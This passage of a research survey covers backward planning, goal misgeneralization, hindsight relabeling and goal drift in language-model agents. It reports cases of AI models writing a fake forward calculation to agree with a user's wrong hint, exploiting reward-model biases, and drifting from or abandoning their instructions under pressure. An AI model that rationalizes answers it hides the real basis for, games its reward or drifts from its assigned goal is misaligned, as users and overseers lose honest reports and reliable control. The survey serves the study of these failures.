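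This is one step of regression. The goal is a final answer of 4 and the last action is multiplying by 5, so the cosine must equal 0.8 beforehand. A classical planner would then check this condition against the initial state and reject the plan if the condition did not hold. Claude had no way to check the cosine, so it wrote down the number it needed, treating an unverified subgoal as a fact.

The user presumably wanted the correct answer, but Claude worked toward a different goal, agreeing with the user. Both goals lead to the same answer whenever the user is right, so agreement is a plausible proxy for correctness. Backward reasoning serves such a goal efficiently because it produces exactly the steps the goal requires. The written solution hides the backward reasoning, since it runs from the cosine to the answer as an honest calculation would. A forward reasoner could serve the same goal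 by trying different cosines until one gave 4, so the direction of reasoning didn't create the wrong goal.

It is unclear whether this was goal misgeneralization. If training rewarded Claude for agreeing with users who were wrong, the cause was a faulty reward rather than misgeneralization. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't trace why the model attended to the suggestion.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) looked for similar behavior on a larger scale. The researchers gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert had chosen A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they called its reasoning motivated. They set aside cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint and trained probes to identify motivated reasoning in the rest. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning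 did about as well as a separate language model, GPT-5-nano, that had read all of it. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better.

The early result shows that a model's activations can reveal, before it gives its reasons, that it will follow a hint, but not that it works back from the hint step by step. Hints changed answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, so the probe may partly be detecting questions on which the model is easily swayed. In two of the models, another probe identified the hinted answer at the end of the reasoning at least 86 percent of the time. Its accuracy was high even when the model had rejected the hint, so, as with the rhymes, information can be present in the activations without determining the output.

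Models also justify answers after the fact when nobody has given them a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured this at 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues' example came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the less reliable models of that period.

### Tracing the goal itself

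Researchers can sometimes look for an agent's goal directly instead of inferring it from the agent's plans. Lindsey and colleagues examined a language model that others had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. The language model's training text described many such biases, and training rewarded it for acting on some of them. It then began acting on others too, such as reward models' supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

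A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried, whatever the subject. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent. Recommending chocolate in recipes, a behavior that training had directly rewarded, depended more on pathways that bypassed the bias features. So the same model seems to have learned both a general goal and a separate habit that served it. The researchers instilled this goal on purpose, so the case shows how an unwanted goal can spread to new behavior, but not how one arises by accident.

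The Sokoban and rhyming experiments didn't test whether a network that plans backward keeps its intended goal after a distribution shift. Taufeeque and colleagues cited goal misgeneralization as a reason for their 2024 study. With a modified output stage, their network solved some levels much larger than those in training. In the 2025 study, strengthening the weights that extend paths let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level after training on 10-by-10 levels. Both were tests of capability, because the task was still to push boxes onto visible targets and no proxy goal competed with it.

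To test which goal the agent has learned, an experimenter could train it on levels where the targets are always beside the right-hand wall, then test it on levels where they are elsewhere. If backward chains started at the wall instead of at the targets, the experimenter could see that the agent had the wrong goal before it moved. The experimenter could then weaken the weights that extend paths backward, or those that extend them forward, and see whether the agent's choice between wall and targets changed. This would come close to varying only the search direction within one trained network, but the same weights also erase blocked paths, so weakening them would probably cause capability failures too.

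## Language models asked to plan from the goal

Asking a language model to plan backward from the goal is much easier than working out from its activations which way it plans, and researchers can check every step of the written plan. Whether backward planning helps depends on the model and the structure of the problem.

### A hallway near the goal

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with three doors. Each door leads to a room, and each of those rooms leads to two more. One of the six far rooms opens onto a hallway, and the charger's room is at the other end. Breadth-first search explores every place one move away, then every place two moves away, and so on. Each lookup of where a place leads counts as one search step.

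Searching forward, the robot looks up the hall, the three near rooms, the six far rooms and the hallway, for a total of 11 steps. Searching backward, it looks up the charger's room, the hallway, one far room and one near room. The near room leads to the hall, so the backward search finds the same route in 4 steps.

The hallway is a bottleneck, a narrow part of the problem that every solution passes through. Searching from the end nearer the bottleneck takes less computation because there are fewer branches to explore. If the robot had to go from the charger's room to the hall instead, forward search would take 4 steps and backward search 11. This fits Suda's finding that neither direction is inherently faster.

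Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, tested whether a language model could benefit from bottlenecks in the same way. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. The model had to find the shortest path through a graph of numbered nodes, turn one list of numbers into another using operations such as reversing it, and rearrange four blocks in Blocksworld. For backward planning, the prompt gave the same start and goal but asked for the steps in reverse order. The model attempted each problem up to six times, checked its own candidate plans and submitted one.

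In the graph problems, planning in either direction generally worked better when breadth-first search needed fewer steps in that direction. But GPT-4o was worse at planning backward overall. The table shows success rates over 200 trials in four of the ten settings.

| Setting | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Forward or backward at random | Forward or flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed graphs, 12 nodes | 62.5% | 29.0% | 67.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
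| Undirected graphs, 12 nodes | 82.5% | 74.5% | 84.5% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Lists (shift, reverse, swap) | 50.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Blocksworld | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 48.5% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that language models are worse at planning backward because they write from left to right and because of biases in their training data. The layout of the prompt may also matter. For directed graphs, where each connection goes only one way, the prompt listed the nodes that each node points to, so a model had to search the whole list to find the nodes that point to the goal. Undirected graphs don't have this problem, and the gap between forward and backward planning was much smaller on them.

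### Turning the problem around

The "flipped" column shows Ren and colleagues' remedy. The model swaps the start and the goal, plans forward in the new problem, and then reverses the order of the steps. Each action must also be replaced with its opposite. For example, if the flipped plan puts the yellow block on the red one, the final plan takes the yellow block off.

Flipping the problem works only if every action has an inverse. A cook can't plan an omelet this way, because the flipped problem starts with a cooked omelet and no available action turns it back into eggs. One-way connections in a graph have no inverse either, so GPT-4o first had to rewrite the graph with every arrow reversed, and it sometimes made mistakes. Regression doesn't need inverses because it identifies what must be true before an action, such as putting the eggs in the pan, without having to undo that action.

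Flipping also changes the goal when the goal is incomplete. A Blocksworld goal may specify only that the red block is on the orange one, but a starting state must give the position of every block, so GPT-4o had to invent positions for the others. Ren and colleagues give this as the reason flipping did worse than forward planning in Blocksworld. Inventing these details resembles the mistake in hindsight relabeling of treating an entire final state as the goal. A plan that reaches the invented state still achieves the original goal, as long as the model has kept the red block on the orange one.

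Flipping alone did about as well as forward planning in most settings. Choosing at random between the original and the flipped problem for each attempt raised success by 3 to 17.5 percentage points over forward planning in nine of the ten settings. In the tenth, forward planning already succeeded 99 percent of the time. Some of the gain came from making the attempts more varied. In one Blocksworld problem, GPT-4o kept trying to move a block before unstacking it, and planning from the goal avoided the error.

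When Ren and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to look for a bottleneck, it chose the planning direction with fewer search steps 78.5 percent of the time in undirected graphs and 60.5 percent of the time in directed ones.

### How well current models plan

Language models have become much better at planning since then. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can require more than 1,000 steps. The models wrote their plans without tools, and a separate program checked each plan. The classical planners had half an hour per problem. The results below are from a version updated in May 2026.

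| Planner or model | Problems solved | Solved with names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The random strings remove clues such as the word "truck". Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so familiarity may have helped it there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the ordinary names. But the models used far more computation than the planners, and classical planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues did not compare forward with backward planning.

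Some kinds of planning are still difficult for newer models. On *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark about spatial relations such as connection, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8 percent on planning, the best of the models tested on the main set. It scored 81.9 percent on the easy planning problems, where people scored 99.9 percent.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific weakness that could affect backward planning. The study gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action can run and what it changes, but helped much less with questions about which situations are reachable and which facts are landmarks, meaning facts that must hold at some point in every plan. Being in the hallway is a landmark for the robot, and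 finding landmarks is a large part of planning backward. However, the questions did not test regression itself, and models larger than those tested may not have the same weakness.

### Models that fill in the end first

A standard language model has to write the first step of a plan before the last. A diffusion language model starts with every position blank and can fill the positions in any order. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, compared the two kinds of model on star-shaped graphs, in which several arms extend from a center. The task is to write the path from the center to the tip of a given arm. The first step out of the center is a guess unless the model has traced the whole arm. A model that works backward from the tip never has to choose, because each node has only one neighbor closer to the center.

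The researchers trained standard and diffusion models from scratch with nearly the same network, on up to 50 million different graphs, and tested them on 20,000 others. They counted how many examples a model needed before it reliably got more than 95 percent of the paths entirely right. As the graphs got larger, this number rose steeply for standard models and much more slowly for diffusion models. Some standard models had not reached the threshold after 50 million examples.

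The diffusion models learned to fill in the path from the goal back to the start, although their training didn't specify that order. On a path of 20 nodes, a model that filled in one or two nodes at a time got more than 99 percent of them right on average, but accuracy fell to 76 percent with four at a time and 36 percent with eight. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the models had found a shortcut and had not really learned to look ahead.

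The models didn't always start from the goal. In another task, the graph branched near both the start and the goal, and the prompt named a node in the middle. The model worked outward from the middle, where the path was unambiguous. When a model had to write a ten-node path in two blocks, it filled the first block forward and the second mostly backward, because it had no access to the goal's end of the path while writing the first.

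The researchers also trained the standard and diffusion models to write the path in reverse, from goal to start. The standard models then needed about as many examples as the diffusion models. They learned the same task much faster when they could write from the goal, which is unusually direct evidence about the effect of direction. However, this evidence concerns how quickly a model becomes competent. Both kinds of model learned early in training to copy the start and the goal to the ends of the path, and had trouble only with the nodes between them. When they failed, they therefore probably wrote broken paths to the right goal, which are capability failures.

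Full-sized diffusion models also did well on puzzles such as Sudoku. Trainin and colleagues caution that the models they compared differ in size and training, so these results can't isolate the effect of writing order.

### Breaking the goal into parts

A model can also work backward from a goal while it searches forward for a solution. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model searches forward by extending partial solutions and combining pieces of different ones. The model also works backward by splitting the task into a tree of subgoals, each with its own test. If no candidate solution fully meets a subgoal, the model can split it further.

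The system uses the tree to score candidates. If V(n, g) is the result of testing candidate n on goal g, between 0 and 1, the score is

s(n, g) = αV(n, g) + (1 − α) × (average of s(n, g′) over the subgoals g′ of g),

where α sets how much the test of the goal itself counts. A candidate that fully passes a goal's test scores 1 for it, whatever its subgoal scores. With α at one half, a candidate that fails the whole task but meets one of its two subgoals scores 0.25. The search can therefore tell it apart from a candidate that has achieved nothing.

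The two-way search helped most when complete solutions were rare. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions that require facts from several documents. Its initial accuracy was 4.0 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it to 2.1 percent, because 93 percent of the groups of attempts contained no success to learn from. Training on solutions from a standard tree search gave 4.3 percent, and training on solutions from the two-way search gave 9.1 percent.

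The two-way search also helped without further training. With the same amount of computation for each method, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 49.4 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems using two-way search, 46.7 percent by taking the most common of several answers, and 43.3 percent using tree search. On programming problems, it solved 37.1 percent with two-way search and 34.0 percent with tree search.

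In a test on logic puzzles, removing the backward search eliminated the benefit. But this also removed the partial scores, leaving the forward search with little to guide it. The result shows that the partial scores mattered, and a list of milestones drawn up from the start of the task might have worked as well.

Other results on subgoals are mixed. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that planning with subgoals raised Gemini's success rate on website tasks by about 10 percentage points. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), having a leading model first divide a robot's task into subtasks took longer and didn't improve results, possibly because the model already planned well enough without a separate list.

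Working backward can also mean starting a model's training near the goal. In Du, Liu and colleagues' *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), an agent first practices from states close to the end of a successful example, then from earlier and earlier ones, but the trained agent still acts forward. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters trained this way completed 96.1 percent of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and outperformed models trained with competing methods.

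### Writing down states or needs

*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a notation that can record a search in either direction. In one problem, an agent has one unit each of A, B and C and needs one unit of G. One rule turns A and B into D, and another turns C and D into G. A forward trace records the state, meaning what the agent has: A, B and C, then C and D, then G. A backward trace, which is regression applied to quantities, records what the agent still needs: G, then C and D, then A, B and C. It stops there because the agent has all three.

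The notation would suit a direct comparison, but Li and colleagues trained their models only on forward traces. They compared breadth-first search with depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it can before trying another. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters trained on both strategies produced a valid search and a valid plan for 99.2 percent of 1,000 new problems. Models trained on only one strategy scored slightly lower, at 98.8 percent for breadth-first and 97.7 percent for depth-first.

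Models of several sizes made most of their first mistakes in tracking which states they had already visited. Li and colleagues took 767 such cases and restarted the model just before each mistake. Without help, 87 percent of the continuations ended in a valid plan, but only 17 percent also had a valid search. A written search can therefore contain errors even when the plan works, so a trace that runs backward from the goal wouldn't prove that the model found its plan that way.

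### Would direction change the goal?

All these comparisons state the task in the prompt and score the model's success at it. They show that the direction of planning can affect how well a model performs. GPT-4o planned worse backward, while standard models learned star graphs faster when they wrote from the goal. Because no proxy goal competed with the stated one, the comparisons don't show which goal a model would pursue if its training had left the goal ambiguous. A model with a low score may still have reached the stated goal, since Ren and colleagues counted a valid path to the right node as a failure if it wasn't the shortest.

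Li and colleagues' notation could help fill this gap. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on forward traces and another on backward traces of the same problems, with the last resource on the list always as the goal. Both copies could learn to make the last resource and ignore the stated goal. The experimenter would then name a different resource as the goal and see which one each copy made. A backward trace begins with the goal, so a wrong goal would be visible in its first line. Writing the goal first might also make the model less likely to ignore it, in which case direction would affect goal generalization itself.

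### How a condition can disappear

Suppose someone asks a robot to bring the cake in from the backyard and to keep the dog indoors throughout. A language model might divide this into going to the backyard, picking up the cake, returning to the kitchen and putting the cake down. Every subgoal is correct, but none includes keeping the dog indoors. That condition is easy to leave out because it applies to the whole task rather than to any one step.

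A classical planner given "dog in backyard" as a condition to avoid can't lose that condition this way, but a language model may drop it from its list of subgoals.

Suppose Xu and colleagues' scoring formula is used with α set to one half, and the test for the whole task checks that the dog stays indoors. A plan that fetches the cake but lets the dog out fails that test and meets all four subgoals, so it scores 0.5. A partial plan that keeps the dog indoors and has met two subgoals scores 0.25. The search would be more likely to build on the first plan, though the failed test would still show that the task was unsolved. In the mathematics and programming experiments, the model wrote the test for the whole task itself. If it omitted the dog from that test as well as from the subgoals, the first plan would score 1. The robot would then competently pursue an incomplete goal, although the original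 request was complete.

Language models make errors even when they only restate a goal. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models turn video game testers' informal goals into formal planning goals. The models were right more than 92 percent of the time, and the best reached 96 percent. Repeatedly dividing a goal requires restating it several times. If each restatement had an independent 95 percent chance of preserving the meaning, the meaning would survive five in a row only about 77 percent of the time.

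One safeguard is to keep the original request and check the result against it. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) uses language models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The model is guided by a hierarchy of subgoals, which the researchers assume may be incomplete or partly wrong. Every prompt includes the original problem, and the search starts from it. A bad subgoal can waste time, but it can't make Lean accept a proof of a different theorem. Everyday requests rarely come with such an exact test, and an agent that plans forward can also lose track of one of the request's conditions during a long task.

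## Language-model agents: relabeled training data and goal drift

A language-model agent can lose part of a request during training or while it works. When developers rewrite requests so that they can train on failed attempts, a condition in the original request can disappear. As the agent works, it builds up a long record of its own steps, which can come to influence its next action more than the request does.

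### Rewriting the request to fit the failure

In the bit-flipping task, hindsight relabeling could use the final row of bits as the new goal. When an agent has clicked through a dozen web pages, the final state is not in the form of a request, so developers have a language model summarize what the agent achieved and write a new request that the same actions satisfy.

Suppose a user asks a household agent to bring in the cake and keep the dog indoors. The agent props the back door open and fetches the cake, and the dog gets out. The language model reads in the summary that the cake is in the kitchen, and rewrites the request as "Bring the cake in from the backyard". The record correctly demonstrates this new request, and the agent can learn from it how to fetch a cake, but nothing in the pair shows that propping the door open was a mistake. If many rewritten requests lose their conditions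 like this, the agent gets little practice in adjusting its actions to conditions. "Bring the cake in and let the dog out" would fit the record equally well, and would preserve the connection between the wording of the request and where the dog ends up.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) automates relabeling for language agents in four stages. A detector sorts failed attempts into six types, such as incomplete work and violated constraints, and discards those with serious faults or nothing worth keeping. An extractor then lists what the agent found and did, using only what the record supports. Next, a relabeler (GPT-4o mini) writes a new request. It sees the original request only as a guide to style and is told not to reuse it. A separate model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the new request against the record. The relabeler gets up to three tries to write a request that both models accept with enough confidence,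 although the system can fall back on one that only the relabeler accepted. The last stage turns the accepted pairs of requests and attempts into training examples.

The tests used WebArena, a set of tasks on websites such as shops and forums, and ToolBench, in which an agent calls online services. GPT-3.5 Turbo, deliberately chosen as a weak model, supplied 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts on WebArena, and 5,000 failed and 2,000 successful ones on ToolBench. The system accepted new requests for 71.5 percent of the WebArena failures and 75.5 percent of the ToolBench failures. The table shows success rates on tasks not in the training data.

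| Model | WebArena, trained on successes only | WebArena, with relabeled failures | ToolBench, trained on successes only | ToolBench, with relabeled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 29.9% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.9% | 37.7% | 75.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8% | 26.5% | 61.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4% | 24.8% | 58.3% | 69.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.9 percent on WebArena when trained on the same failures without rewritten requests. This was lower than its score when trained on successes alone, so extra data was not enough to produce the gain. But a version with randomly assigned requests scored 20.4 percent, so part of the gain may not depend on accurate requests.

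### What the label checks could miss

Three annotators checked samples of the accepted pairs and judged 97.1 percent valid on WebArena and 96.0 percent on ToolBench. On WebArena, the error rate was 5.9 percent with the relabeler as the only judge (10 errors in 169 pairs) and 2.9 percent with an independent verifier (4 in 137), but chance could explain the difference. The annotators did not see the original requests, so they could judge whether a record satisfied the new request but not whether the new request had dropped something the user cared about.

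In two of Ding's examples, the new request drops some of the user's original conditions. In one, the user wanted an Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that had a Michelin star and a vegan menu and was open after 9 p.m. on Sundays. The new request was only for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The rationale for accepting it was that the missing conditions were "satisfied vacuously".

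In the other example, a user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, wanted a list of open issues that had not been updated in 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, saw that 8 had recent updates, and reported that none were stale. The new request asked for all the user's open issues, and both models accepted it. Ding treats the original task as one with no matching issues, but the agent had not accounted for the other 3. The new request hides this mistake. The record doesn't cleanly demonstrate the new request either, because the agent's final summary mentions only 8 open issues.

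The last stage of the pipeline does make some use of the failure. Besides training the model to imitate each record under its new request, it trains the model to prefer the new request to the original one as a match for the record. If τ is the record, g the original request and ĝ the new one, training increases

log σ(β[log(π(τ | ĝ) / π₀(τ | ĝ)) − log(π(τ | g) / π₀(τ | g))]),

where π is the model, π₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This makes the recorded actions more likely under the new request than under the original, relative to where they started. In the cake example, the agent would learn that its actions suit a user who only wants the cake better than one who also wants the dog kept in. It would not learn which action was wrong, because the formula scores the record as a whole. Without this step, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on WebArena was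 24.0 percent instead of 26.5.

### When relabeling helps

A judge may approve a rewritten task that the agent couldn't do if asked. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter check, giving the rewritten task back to the agent to try again. This turned about half of the failures into successes. The second attempt also gives some protection against mistaking luck for skill, which causes the statistical bias in ordinary relabeling.

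BREW turns lessons from the attempts into written recipes that the agent can look up, without changing the model's weights. It raised success on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, from 53.3 to 61.7 percent for an agent using OpenAI's o3, and on a spreadsheet benchmark from 44.3 to 48.5 percent. These gains are for the whole system, and relabeling is only one part of it.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* gives clearer evidence about when relabeling helps. The robots in this July 2026 study learned by comparing rewards within groups of eight attempts at a task. If all eight failed, the rewards didn't differ, so ordinary training discarded the group. The researchers instead found an instruction that one of the failed attempts had satisfied, scored all eight attempts against it, and trained on both the new instruction and the original task.

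In one simulated task, a robot had to close a microwave. It never succeeded at first, but in some attempts it put a mug inside or pulled the door open. Its success rate stayed at zero with ordinary training but reached 60 percent by step 60 with relabeling. A physical robot that had to put a green container in a bowl also started with a success rate of zero. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56 percent of the time with relabeling and 22 percent without.

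Relabeling helped most when the failures were varied and the robot had done something recognizable. It also worked better when the labeling model could indicate that nothing of interest had happened or that the correct label was unclear. The new instructions had to match the behavior. When the researchers shuffled them among the groups, success with the microwave fell from 94 percent to zero.

The physical robot often grabbed a roll of tape regardless of its instruction. Relabeling such an attempt as "pick up the tape" teaches the robot which words go with the tape, but the attempt still earns no reward under the original task. In the CAST experiment, the model trained only on hindsight labels largely ignored its instructions. The robots here may have avoided this problem because they trained on two instructions for the same scene, one that their behavior satisfied and one that it did not.

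None of these three studies seems to have tested whether an agent follows its original goal under a distribution shift. Ding found that Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on ToolBench after training on relabeled WebArena failures than after training on WebArena successes alone (66.6 percent to 57.1). Moving from WebArena to ToolBench is a real shift, but the score does not show what the agent pursued when it failed. The robot researchers came closer, because they also measured how often the robot went for the mug when told to close the microwave. That rate fell to zero, but on the task they had trained. A direct test would train one agent on rewritten requests that drop conditions and another on requests that keep them, then give both agents unfamiliar tasks in which a condition rules out the easiest solution.

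### Goal drift in a trading simulation

An agent that starts with the right goal may still drift from it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They measured it in a simulation in which a language model manages a fund's investments, one quarter at a time. In one version, its goal is to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The fastest-growing stocks belong to heavy emitters, so the agent has to choose between lower emissions and higher profit. News articles and investors' emails pressure it to choose profit, but none contains an instruction to do so.

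In the goal-switching experiments, the agent must first pursue profit. Its instructions explain that the fund needs $5 billion in assets to qualify for large environmental investments. Once the fund reaches that amount, the agent must put all its money into low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones. Profit is therefore an explicit subgoal, and the researchers call this first part the instrumental phase. They fixed the phase's length in advance at between 2 and 64 quarters, but the agent has to look up the fund's assets to find out when it is over. They made sure the agent ended the phase with more than 95 percent of its portfolio in high-growth stocks, then scored the next 10 quarters.

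They compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no instrumental phase. Drift through action is

φ_b − φ_e,

where φ is the share of available money that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, in the baseline run b and the test run e. If the shares are 80 and 60 percent, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is

ψ_e − ψ_b,

where ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in the stocks that the agent should have sold. Negative scores count as zero. An agent that puts all its available money into low-emission stocks but leaves half its portfolio in oil companies would score 0 for action. It would score 0.5 for inaction if the baseline portfolio contained no such companies.

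The experiments used four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When pressure was the only difficulty, drift depended heavily on how the goal was worded. With a plain statement of the goal, drift through action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure favored low emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the agent was told that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other.

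Every goal-switching run used the stronger wording, but drift still grew as the instrumental phase got longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly through inaction after 64 quarters. Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action, so the agents were worse at undoing old investments than at choosing new ones.

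### Drift from another agent's history

Newer models drift much less under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When the goal was profit and the models faced 30 quarters of pressure toward low emissions, all five stayed at or near zero drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

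In the next experiment, newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Each had the same instructions and the full record of the run in its context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although they had resisted the same kind of pressure when they started from scratch. Models that reasoned before acting did better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently went back to pursuing profit.

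In another takeover, low emissions were a step toward profit. GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions for 16 or 32 quarters, then acted for 10 more quarters after it should have switched to pursuing profit. When newer models took over from the 32-quarter version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 quarters. Most of the others recognized that their goal was now profit and invested new money to pursue it, but they did not sell the old low-emission stocks. Similarly, in a run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B named the right goal and called two stocks "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had no "explicit sell orders". It kept them even though its instructions were to put its entire budget, including existing investments, into the right stocks.

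Drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while under pressure to put the sickest first. When models took over from an agent under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues think drift was weaker mainly because the task is simpler. Reordering the queue is also part of the agent's normal work, so it can correct an earlier mistake without doing anything as unusual as selling most of a portfolio.

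### How drift differs from goal misgeneralization

Goal drift and goal misgeneralization can produce the same behavior. Drift happens within a single context, while the model's weights stay fixed. Goal misgeneralization comes from training and is stored in the weights, so it would also appear in a new conversation. An experimenter could distinguish them by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same instructions and portfolio, without the record of earlier quarters. If the fresh copy sells the old stocks, the original agent had drifted. If it keeps them, training may have taught it to leave existing investments alone.

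Training can still affect how an agent drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, but resisted abandoning those values. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini went from never violating its instructions to violating them almost constantly when pressured.

The tendency to continue a pattern may come from training, because the earlier part of a text usually helps predict what comes next. Continuing as before would then work like a proxy goal that serves the user's request as long as the record in the context is sound. Inherited drift would be a form of goal misgeneralization that appears only when that record is bad.

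### A leftover subgoal or copied actions

An agent that still buys high-growth stocks after the fund has reached $5 billion may be treating profit as a goal in itself, much as the agents in the keys and chests game did with keys. It may also just be repeating the behavior in the record. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In the paper's example, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs to know about, but it runs three more searches on the same film. The subgoal no longer serves a purpose, but an agent that merely copied its last action would behave the same way.

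Arike and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes. They replaced the instrumental phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower in nearly every case. Distance from the instructions therefore explains little by itself. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with a nonsense sentence. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies and tended to be higher in models that had drifted more in the original experiment, which suggests that imitation matters. However, an agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score for a capability failure. Most of the correlations were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

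In a final experiment, two models continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to drift through action when it continued one by GPT-4o mini. A large gap between the models remained in both cases, so factors other than the record also influenced drift.

Research on simpler tasks also points to imitation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes further mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Showing the model fewer past turns helped considerably, but asking it to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports Sinha and colleagues' finding that letting models think before answering removes this effect. In the trading simulation, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited some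 drift even with thinking turned on.

Agents are sometimes drawn to a means that is no longer useful, and imitation can't explain every case. The grid-crossing agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* had no long record of key collecting to imitate, yet when there was no door to unlock, 75 percent of its wrong moves took it toward the key.

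### Would restating the goal settle it?

Reminding the agent of its final goal once the subgoal is complete would not settle why it keeps pursuing profit. A reminder should correct an agent that had lost sight of low emissions, but it could also interrupt one that was copying its record, because it puts new text just before the next action. An agent that carried on despite the reminder might be copying its record, which would still be in its context, or might have come to value profit.

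Menon and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this test. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited the instructions at the top of its context to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off consistently kept pursuing profit. They were not continuing an old subgoal, because profit had been the whole goal in the first part rather than a step toward low emissions. The models may have been copying their earlier actions or inferring their goal from them. They may also have missed the change, since the researchers didn't mention it in later messages.

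Explicitly telling the agents to include their existing investments made GPT-5 mini recover consistently, but had little or no effect on most of the other models. Some of the apparent drift was therefore probably a misunderstanding. Many of the agents that failed to sell their old stocks could already state the right goal, so a reminder would have given them no new information.

Whether reminders help also seems to depend on their timing and content. Shen and colleagues used a second language model to monitor an agent on search tasks and intervene when the agent seemed to be off course. This raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 1.84 points. After the researchers trained the monitor to judge when and how to intervene, the gain was 6.66 points, with about one intervention per task. In a team of five agents, the untrained monitor made results worse. The interventions could include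 advice on how to do the task, so these results do not isolate the effect of restating the goal. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), a simulated user revised a request several times but never restated the final version at the end, so that benchmark does not test the effect of restating the goal either.

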